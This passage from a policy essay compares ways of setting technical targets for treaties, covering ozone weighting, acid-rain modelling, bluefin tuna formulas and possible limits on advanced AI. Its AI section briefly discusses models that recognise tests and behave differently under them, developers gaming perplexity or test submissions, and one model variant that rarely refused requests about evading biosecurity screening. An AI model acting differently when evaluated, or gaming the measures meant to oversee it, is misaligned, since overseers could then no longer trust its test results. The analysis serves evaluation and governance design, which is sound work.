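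Deadlock favors the side that can accept silence, as government A could and as the countries that wanted later IPCC reports could. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In early December governments put the decision off again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted later reports have already won on the main point without persuading anyone.

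The dispute also spread to the budget, where disagreement could hamper the IPCC's work without anyone contesting its scientific text. The Addis Ababa meeting could not agree a budget for the rest of the cycle, and governments settled the 2027 budget only on 4 December, less than a month before the existing one ran out. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC could continue its work but "under very difficult conditions", Carbon Brief reported.

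A new assessment body could avoid much of this by setting publication dates in its founding rules, timed to the decisions it is supposed to inform. It could also have the authors publish their own summary if governments haven't agreed on one by a certain date. That would give a government that prefers no summary a reason to negotiate.

### Choosing a procedure

Government approval is most useful when states still disagree about whether a danger exists and will have to bargain over it later. In that case, the text should describe the danger but not rank or group countries, because approval has done the most visible damage there. Approval also works better for dangers that change slowly. An IPCC-style cycle would be too slow for AI, on which the UN's panel is to report every year.

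Government approval is a poor choice when a finding automatically triggers legal consequences. If every government must approve the finding, any one of them can block the consequences, and the trigger adds almost nothing to an ordinary negotiation. The experts have to publish such a finding on their own authority, although governments may be reluctant to sign a treaty that allows this.

Expert-only publication also suits narrow technical questions, such as the one the parties asked TEAP about methyl chloroform, because delegates have little to add to the answer. Recording minority views in these reports lets a government see whether any of the experts share its doubts, and gives dissenting experts an alternative to blocking the report.

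The third option is for governments to negotiate a summary of a technical report that they cannot change. The IPCC comes close to this, but its consistency rule allows the chapters to be changed to match the summary. A stricter version would publish the technical report first and forbid later changes except to correct factual errors. It would also print the authors' draft of the summary next to the approved one, so that anyone could see what governments had removed. The treaty should state that its legal duties refer to the technical report, because otherwise each government will quote whichever version suits it.

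Signs of a wrong choice can appear fairly early. With government approval, the clearest sign is that whole subjects keep disappearing from the summary while the chapters still cover them. Fights over outlines, dates and budgets also suggest that governments have found ways to control the findings before anyone writes them down. If the experts publish alone, the more likely signs are that governments stop citing the reports, commission rival studies, or keep sending back the same question in the hope of a different answer. A split has failed when negotiators spend their time arguing over which of the two texts counts.

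## Agreeing on a technical target

Even when experts publish a finding without any government's approval, governments can still disagree about how much harm is too much. They can settle that by agreeing on a technical target, which is a measurable quantity and a limit, before they see the results. Suppose two states agree in January to close a shared fishery if the next survey finds fewer than a million fish, and the June survey finds 800,000. A government that wants to keep fishing can still dispute the survey, but it can't accept the count and argue that 800,000 is plenty, which would have been its easiest reply without the agreement.

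In January neither state knows what the survey will find, which helps them agree. A state with a good private forecast will bargain over the figure of a million as hard as it would over the closure itself. Agreement should therefore be easier when the results are hard to predict, or when the target will apply for so many years that no state can tell how often it will lose.

### What makes a target usable

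Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) argues that climate policy should copy the Montreal Protocol and limit the production and use of fossil fuels, which are visible, controllable and linked to the environmental aim. It contrasts them with "net emissions", a measure that lets a country subtract carbon it expects to remove from the air later, and that is easy to manipulate. The comparison suggests four tests of a target:

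- Rivals can measure it. A state should be able to check another state's figure without taking its word for it.
- The state that is bound can control it. A government can close a factory, but it cannot order the temperature to fall.
- It is linked to the harm, so that meeting the target actually reduces the danger.
- It is hard to game. A state should not be able to improve its figure without improving its conduct.

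These tests often conflict. The thickness of the ozone layer is very closely tied to the harm, but no single government controls it. A government fully controls how many inspectors it hires, but that number may have little to do with the harm.

### Ozone: weighting the chemicals

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, rather than emissions or ozone loss itself. CFCs leak from old refrigerators and foam for decades, and no government could count or stop those leaks. Relatively few factories made the chemicals, so governments knew where to find them. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so one country can check another's trade figures against its own customs records.

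Some of the chemicals destroy much more ozone than others, so the treaty weights each one by its ozone-depleting potential. This is the ozone loss a kilogram of the chemical causes, divided by the loss a kilogram of CFC-11 causes. CFC-11 has a potential of 1, while CFC-113, a solvent, has 0.8. The rules for adding up the weighted amounts are in Article 3, "Calculation of control levels", in UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

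Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113. It exports 200 tonnes of its CFC-11 and imports 100 tonnes of CFC-113.

- Production: (1,000 × 1) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 weighted tonnes
- Consumption: 1,400 + (100 × 0.8) − (200 × 1) = 1,280 weighted tonnes

To halve its consumption, the country has to get down to 640. It could keep 640 tonnes of CFC-11 and give up CFC-113, or keep all 600 tonnes of its CFC-113, which count as 480, and cut CFC-11 to 160 tonnes. Any mix in between that adds up to 640 would also meet the target. Each country can therefore protect the uses it finds hardest to replace without negotiating with anyone about them.

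Weighting also prevents a country from reporting a cut when it has switched to a more damaging chemical. Halon-1301, a fire suppressant, has an ozone-depletion potential of 10. If the treaty counted plain tonnes, a country could replace ten tonnes of CFC-11 with nine of halon-1301 and report a 10 per cent cut while doing nine times the damage. The treaty also counts CFCs and halons in separate groups, so a cut in one cannot offset an excess in the other.

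But the weights measure only ozone depletion. HFCs, which replaced many of the CFCs, have an ozone-depleting potential of zero, so a country could meet every ozone target by switching to them, even though many are powerful greenhouse gases. At Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to limit HFCs too, using weights based on warming.

Production figures are also reliable only if countries report them accurately. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. Scientists elsewhere could detect the emissions because the gas stays in the air for decades and they could sample it without visiting the factories.

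### Acid rain: one goal and different national cuts

Sulphur from power stations drifts across borders and falls as acid rain. In 1985 many European governments agreed on a protocol that required each of them to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels. This target was easy to state and check, but it treated every tonne alike, even though a tonne that lands on a Norwegian lake does more damage than one that blows out to sea.

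The 1994 sulphur protocol started from critical loads, the amounts of deposition that ecosystems can tolerate without significant harm. Soils over limestone neutralise acid and have high critical loads, while thin soils over granite have low ones. National experts mapped the loads in their own countries using shared methods, so a government that doubted the map would often have had to question its own scientists' work.

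Critical loads are closely linked to the harm, but a country cannot control how much sulphur is deposited on its territory, because much of it comes from its neighbours. To link deposition to national emissions, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. RAINS combined estimates of each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them and where the wind carried the sulphur. Users could enter a set of national cuts and see which areas would still receive too much, or enter a deposition goal and have the model search for the cheapest cuts that would reach it.

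Suppose a lake district can tolerate 40 tonnes of sulphur a year but receives 90. Country A emits 300 tonnes, a fifth of which lands there, and Country B emits 400 tonnes, a twentieth of which lands there. Together they account for 80 tonnes, and the other 10 come from elsewhere. The governments decide to close 60 per cent of the 50-tonne gap, so they need to keep 30 tonnes a year out of the lakes.

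Removing a tonne of emissions costs €1,000 in A and €500 in B. Keeping one tonne out of the lakes is still cheaper in A, where it takes a cut of five tonnes and costs €5,000, than in B, where it takes a cut of 20 tonnes and costs €10,000. The cheapest plan is for A to cut 150 tonnes, half its emissions, while B does nothing, for a total of €150,000. To get the same result with equal percentage cuts, both countries would have to cut emissions by 37.5 per cent, at a total cost of €187,500.

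The real negotiators found that they could not meet every critical load, so they worked from a goal of closing 60 per cent of the gap between deposition and critical loads. This goal required very different cuts from different countries, and several governments accepted smaller cuts than the model had calculated or insisted on later deadlines. In the example, A might well ask why it should pay the whole bill. The model cannot justify that division of costs, because it finds the cheapest plan, not necessarily a fair one.

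Sulphur emissions fell steeply afterwards, but the protocol was only partly responsible. Power stations were also switching from coal to gas, and much of eastern Europe's heavy industry had collapsed.

### Bluefin tuna: the quota of 2006

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets one catch limit for bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean and another for the western Atlantic. A committee of scientists advises on the limits. ICCAT has 60 member countries, according to Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026).

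In 2006 the scientists warned that the eastern bluefin stock would collapse without strong measures. According to the US fisheries agency's *United States Makes Push for Bluefin Tuna Recovery* (2006), the United States proposed a limit of 15,000 tonnes, in line with the scientists' advice. The European Commission proposed 29,500 tonnes for 2007, falling to 25,500 by 2010. The United States demanded a roll-call vote, the first in ICCAT's history, and lost ten to eight.

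The American account is partisan, and the United States had much less to lose in the east than the countries that fished there. But *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean* also found that in the years before 2007 ICCAT routinely set quotas above scientific advice and enforced them weakly. The previous limit was 32,000 tonnes, while scientists estimated the actual catch at 50,000 or more. ICCAT's *Report of the 2006 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2007) mentions increasing uncertainty about catches, particularly in the Mediterranean. Governments had not agreed on how to set a catch limit based on the state of the stock, or on a reliable way to tell whether anyone was keeping to it.

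### What changed before the formula

ICCAT now calculates bluefin catch limits with a formula, but it adopted this only in 2022, after the eastern stock had recovered. *Economic expenditures by recreational anglers in a recovering atlantic bluefin tuna fishery* dates the turnaround to 2007, when ICCAT introduced a 15-year recovery plan. Under growing international pressure, ICCAT cut the eastern quota to less than 13,000 tonnes by 2011 and improved surveillance. In 2011 it also revised its rules on catch documents, which record where traded bluefin came from, and on their electronic version.

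It is less clear how well fleets obeyed the new quotas. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* records eastern catches falling from about 61,000 tonnes in 2007 to under 10,000 in 2011, which would put them well within the limit. Pew Charitable Trusts (2012) cites a study that estimated catches exceeded the quotas by 77 per cent between 2008 and 2011. These figures conflict, but either would mean a large fall, since a catch 77 per cent above a 13,000-tonne limit would be about 23,000 tonnes, less than half the 2006 estimate.

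As the stock recovered, ICCAT raised the eastern quota from 13,500 tonnes in 2014 to 23,655 in 2017, according to *More landings for higher profit?*. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "Endangered" to "Least Concern". The formula caused none of this, but it can show whether governments will accept a calculated limit once they have one.

### How the formula computes a catch

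The members knew they had a problem. The preamble to the 2022 rule, ICCAT (2022), recalls that they "often had difficulties in deciding" the catch limit on the basis of scientific advice. The new management procedure has the scientists calculate a limit for each area every three years:

1. They take five indices of how many fish there are, such as larval surveys, aerial surveys and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. They scale each index to average 1 over a reference period, combine the five into a weighted average, and then average three years of the result. Call this number *J*.
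2. They set a provisional limit in proportion to *J*. If *J* is below 1, they use *J*² instead, which lowers the limit faster than the stock is shrinking. At *J* = 0.5, the provisional limit is half what simple proportion would give.
3. They divide the provisional limit by the current limit and take the square root, which dampens the change.
4. They allow a rise of no more than 20 per cent or a fall of no more than 35 per cent, and ignore changes smaller than 1,000 tonnes in the east or 50 in the west.

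If the current limit is 40,000 tonnes and the provisional limit is 52,900, the ratio is 1.3225 and its square root is 1.15, so the new limit is 46,000. If the provisional limit is 10,000, the square root is 0.5, so the cap applies and the limit falls to 26,000. This gives fishing companies time to adjust, but a stock that has really crashed stays under heavy fishing for another three years unless someone intervenes.

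Governments still had to set the goals, but they did so before seeing the results. They wanted at least a 60 per cent chance that each stock would be neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing, and no more than a 15 per cent chance that either would fall below a danger level. The scientists tested candidate formulas against 48 computer models of how the fish might behave over 30 years. Some of the tuning was meant to help the fishery as much as the fish. For example, the designers tripled the weights of three western indices to avoid a steep drop in the western catch limit during the 2030s.

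The indices have weaknesses too. Catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks if boats improve their equipment or the fish gather in a few places. In 2023 and 2024, the fishing operations behind the Moroccan and Portuguese trap index changed so much that the scientists left those years out. With five indices for each area, they could drop one and still run the formula.

### When the formula gave two answers

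ICCAT's members must adopt a limit based on the formula's result unless the scientists identify "exceptional circumstances". In 2025, when the formula was next due to be applied, the scientists had a new estimate of the western stock, based on how often their samples contained closely related fish. This estimate suggested that the stock was healthier than the models had assumed. The scientists could not agree on whether this counted as an exceptional circumstance, so they gave the members two sets of results, one from the adopted formula and one from a version retuned to the new evidence.

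| | East (tonnes) | West (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| Adopted formula | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| Retuned formula | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| Limit set for 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

The members chose the higher figure in the east and set a limit above both figures in the west. The western limit is exactly 20 per cent higher than the adopted formula's result, so it rose by 13 per cent instead of falling by 6 per cent. ICCAT (2025) still described both new limits as based on the current management procedures. On a plain reading of the 2022 rule, the adopted formula's result should have applied, because the scientists had not identified exceptional circumstances. Other designers could avoid this ambiguity by stating which number applies when the experts disagree.

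Still, the 2006 limit was nearly double the advice, while the largest excess for 2025 is 20 per cent, in the smaller fishery. Members also knew that the eastern stock was doing well, so the formula has not yet required a painful cut there.

A recent decision on tuna fishing fits this pattern. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that countries fishing the eastern Pacific agreed in September on a strategy for Pacific bluefin that permits slightly larger catches now and reduces them automatically if the stock declines again. The stock had once fallen to 2.6 per cent of its historic size but had since recovered substantially. At the same meeting, the countries could not agree on a similar framework for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack. Governments may find it easier to accept an automatic rule when it initially raises their catch.

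### Dividing the limit

A limit on the total catch does not bind any particular country until members divide it. In 2025 much of the bargaining over bluefin concerned national shares. Europêche, the European fishing industry's association, complains in *ICCAT* that the EU gave up part of its share to make room for other countries' claims, and that Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal entered the fishery.

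Countries can also argue about what counts towards a share. In February 2026 ICCAT circulated a letter in which the United States said it intended to give its whole western bluefin quota to commercial boats and report recreational catches without counting them against the quota. The European Union objected that the formula covers all fish killed, whoever catches them. If every country exempted part of its fleet, each could stay within its quota while the total catch went over the limit.

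Atlantic yellowfin tuna has a total catch limit but no agreed national shares, and fleets have exceeded the limit for 12 years running. Because no government has its own quota, boats can catch too much without any government breaking one. ICCAT's scientists have repeatedly asked for an allocation, but Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that members again failed to agree on one in November 2026. A new assessment in 2027 may lower the limit, which would leave less to share and probably make agreement harder.

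### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Countries choose catch limits, but there may also be natural thresholds, such as a stock size below which a fishery collapses. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where such a threshold is, and avoiding it is clearly worth the cost, their agreement is in effect self-enforcing, because any country that breaks it brings the disaster on itself as well.

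Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. When the threshold was 150 chips, a group could reach it if each member gave fifteen, which cost €6 per person. The students made nonbinding proposals for the total and nonbinding pledges, and then decided what to give.

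There were four versions of the game, with ten groups playing each:

- When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight groups avoided the loss.
- When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it.
- When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none did.
- When both were uncertain, none did.

In the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, average contributions fell to just under 80 chips, although students in these groups had proposed larger totals than those in the other groups. Sixteen of the 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of success. The other four had at least an 80 per cent risk of losing, and all four lost.

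The incentives explain much of this. Suppose the students know the threshold is 150, and nine of them each give 15 chips. The tenth can save €6 by giving nothing, but will then lose €15. If they know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by just one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, and every chip also pays each student €0.05. A €1 chip is therefore worth only €0.20 to its buyer, but €2 to the group of ten. Everyone would gain if they all bought the €1 chips, but each student does better by leaving that to the others.

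In this game, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the science narrows the range of possible thresholds to less than about 15.8 chips. That figure is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, the chip's price minus its €0.05 return. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested five ranges, with 100 students in each.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
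|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. But when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, no group avoided it. The results for a known threshold and for the widest range exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

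Experiments with students playing for a few euros cannot show where the dividing line lies for states, or that states would succeed eight times in ten. The players had identical costs, which made fifteen chips each an obvious fair split. They had no voters or industries to answer to, and nothing to gain from a rival's loss. They also knew the exact range of possible thresholds, whereas governments argue about the range. But a selfish government still has reason to leave the effort to others if no single country's effort changes the risk very much, and people in the experiments often did this even after promising not to.

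Better science from an assessment body may therefore have no effect on cooperation for a long time and then a large one. In the game, a panel that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have greatly improved the students' knowledge without saving any group. Climate Central reported Barrett's view that the uncertainty about the real climate threshold can never come close to zero. If he is right, governments can't rely on fear of the threshold to sustain cooperation, and a treaty needs its own penalties.

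### The 1.5°C and 2°C goals

The climate goals are an obvious objection to relying on targets, because nearly every government has accepted them and emissions have continued. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2°C and calls for efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Barrett and Dannenberg judged in 2012 that the Copenhagen pledges virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the 2°C goal.

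Global temperature does reasonably well on three of the four tests. Several countries measure it independently, it is closely linked to the harm, and it would be very hard for a government to fake. But no government controls it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own contribution and has no legal duty to achieve it, so the world can miss the goal without any country breaking a limit. The yellowfin fishery has the same problem.

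The sulphur negotiators faced a similar problem with deposition and solved it by calculating national cuts. Climate negotiators could similarly divide the carbon budget among countries. But that would decide how the burden is shared, and governments removed even charts of emissions by country group from the IPCC's 2014 summary.

The goals also don't mark a known point where the damage rises sharply. As far as anyone can tell, 2.1°C of warming would be somewhat worse than 1.9°C, with some unknown chance of crossing a dangerous threshold in between. A single country that emits a little more changes that chance only slightly, as does a student who keeps back one chip. It is also hard to tell exactly when the world has missed a goal. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but the 1.5°C goal refers to a long-term average, which scientists can confirm only years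 later.

The goals have still had some influence. They gave scientists a fixed question to answer, and in 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted net-zero dates, some in law. These targets at least apply to individual countries, but they rely on the same net accounting that Legal Planet describes as easy to manipulate.

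## Choosing a technical target for advanced AI

Negotiators who wanted to limit advanced AI would have to choose a technical target. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, a measure of its general ability, and a list of things no AI system may do. As with limits on fishing catches or sulphur emissions, negotiators would need to ask whether rivals can measure the target, whether developers can control it, whether it tracks the harm, and whether it resists gaming.

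### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, for instance after an alert from its expert panel. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10²⁶. Under both laws, exceeding the threshold is allowed but brings extra duties. A treaty could instead use such a threshold as a ceiling. The highest estimate for any model in Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

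Developers have good control over compute because they can estimate how many operations a training run will take before they start it, and they can stop at the limit. Rivals can also get some idea of one another's totals, because large runs need large buildings full of chips. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ about 2,900. A foreign intelligence service would probably notice the larger cluster, but the smaller one could pass for an ordinary data centre. Exact totals are harder to get because companies usually keep them secret. About half the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

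A fixed limit also weakens over time, because better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates this reduction by comparing models' capability scores with the compute that went into them, then separating the effect of extra compute from that of better software. In an earlier study of language models from 2012 to 2023, Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. At threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The margin of error was wide, from five to 14 months per halving, so the requirement after two years could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

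The pace may have picked up since. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports his clarification that the count covers every stage of training. A reader pointed out in reply that the company's strongest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most."

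Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, that tenfold cut offsets a little over two years of progress. A treaty could schedule the limit to fall every year, but governments would have to guess the rate. Suppose they lowered it threefold a year while the compute needed fell fivefold. After three years, a developer could legally use almost five times the compute needed to reach the ability the original limit was supposed to prevent. A falling limit also applies to more and more small developers, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous.

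Compute limits also raise the problem of relative power. Two states that both stop at 10²⁵ operations may end up with models of very different capability, so the state with weaker software has reason to refuse the limit. Compute rules can also affect companies unequally. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so he expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models and affect it more than most other developers.

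Developers can also make a model more capable without more training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming stronger models would come from larger training runs just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning uses compute every time someone asks a question, none of which counts towards a limit on training compute. Training compute is probably more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than as the limit itself.

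### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do in agreed tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the help raises the success rate. If 10 of 100 novices succeed alone and 25 of 100 succeed with the model, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, give or take 10.

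Some companies name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest models, sorts many of its tests by whether they relate to a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

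A limit on a model's abilities is tied much more closely to the harm than a limit on the number of operations used to train it. But developers have less control over whether they comply, because they cannot reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce. A company could exceed the limit by accident and find out only afterwards. A treaty can deal with this by restricting what a developer may do with such a model, such as releasing it, rather than making the discovery itself a violation.

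### What a test score can settle

Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model that can complete more than 50 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks. Inspectors test a model on 100 independent tasks from that class, and it completes 54. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 10 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 44 to 64 per cent. The developer's government can correctly argue from this result that the true rate may well be under 50 per cent, and its rival can correctly argue that it is probably over.

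The treaty therefore needs a decision rule as well as a limit, and the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Decision rule | Highest score that allows release |
|---|---|
| The score alone decides | 50 |
| The developer must show that the true rate is below 50% | 40 |
| The inspectors must show that the true rate is above 50% | 59 |

Better tests shrink the disputed zone, but slowly. A score of 54 per cent clearly differs from 50 only when the test has at least about 600 tasks, and those tasks have to be independent. If the 100 tasks were ten sets of ten near-copies, they would provide only about as much information as ten tasks, and the interval around 54 would stretch from 23 to 85.

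Good tasks can be scarce, because testers need problems whose answers no model has seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a biology test that OpenAI built from 21 unpublished experimental results collected from seven academics. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. A test with 21 pass-or-fail items would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, which is far too wide for a treaty.

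The rule should also fix how many attempts a developer gets. A model whose true rate is exactly 50 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of scoring 40 or lower on 100 tasks. If a developer tests 20 slightly different versions, there is about a 44 per cent chance that at least one scores that low, and the developer could submit that one.

The version that inspectors receive matters just as much. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model with different safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants shared the same underlying model, so inspections under a treaty that did not specify the safeguards could produce either result. SecureBio also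 had only four days of access before it delivered its preliminary findings.

Tests become less useful for measuring progress as AI models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly exceed 93 per cent, and a treaty with a limit of 95 per cent would never have restricted anyone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, describes the problem more generally, stating that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

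A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, even if the developer has not cheated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports increased signs of such recognition. If a model completes 30 per cent of tasks under test and 70 per cent in ordinary use, the margin of error around 30 does not account for the difference, and adding test tasks only narrows the margin around the wrong number.

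Rival states would want to check all this for themselves, and companies have good reasons not to let them. METR was able to share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The conflict would be sharper between states, because evidence that a model is dangerous may also show a rival how to build one.

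### Perplexity as a limit on general ability

OpenAI has proposed limiting general ability instead of testing for particular dangers. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that safety standards should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting AI's ability relative to people's.

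Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to do this from an enormous body of text. Suppose a model is tested on a four-word sequence it has not seen before, and it gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is about 1.39.

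*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, which put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pretraining loss repairs one defect of compute thresholds, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. It is also easy to control, since developers can watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop at an agreed value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling it a natural metric to build limits around.

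Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and would allow looser limits later as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

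Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The one with the clearest evidence is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own index of overall ability:

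| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic designed the index and competes with OpenAI, so one might trust the scores a little less, but Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own graph in much the same way, as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

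In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore leave about 52 per cent of the progress in place, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. The real slowdown could also be smaller, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer lower perplexity, but halving the pace might still be worthwhile.

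Kaplan also thinks companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to words that do occur, however capable it is in every other way. A company could more subtly move a tenth of the model's probability onto nonsense words and filter them out during use. Every correct word would then get 0.9 times its old probability, which adds 0.105 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.80 would appear to have a loss of 0.905, about the same as GPT-4's. Inspectors with access to the model could catch this, but a rival who received only the number could not.

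Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models learning unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a company could increase the risk while complying with the limit. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that Anthropic also raised the possibility that labs would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

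Losses are also hard to compare between labs. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on their own data in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The units differ partly because models read text in pieces, often shorter than a word, and each developer divides text differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the page into 100 pieces and the other into 110, their losses per piece are 1.00 and 0.91, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

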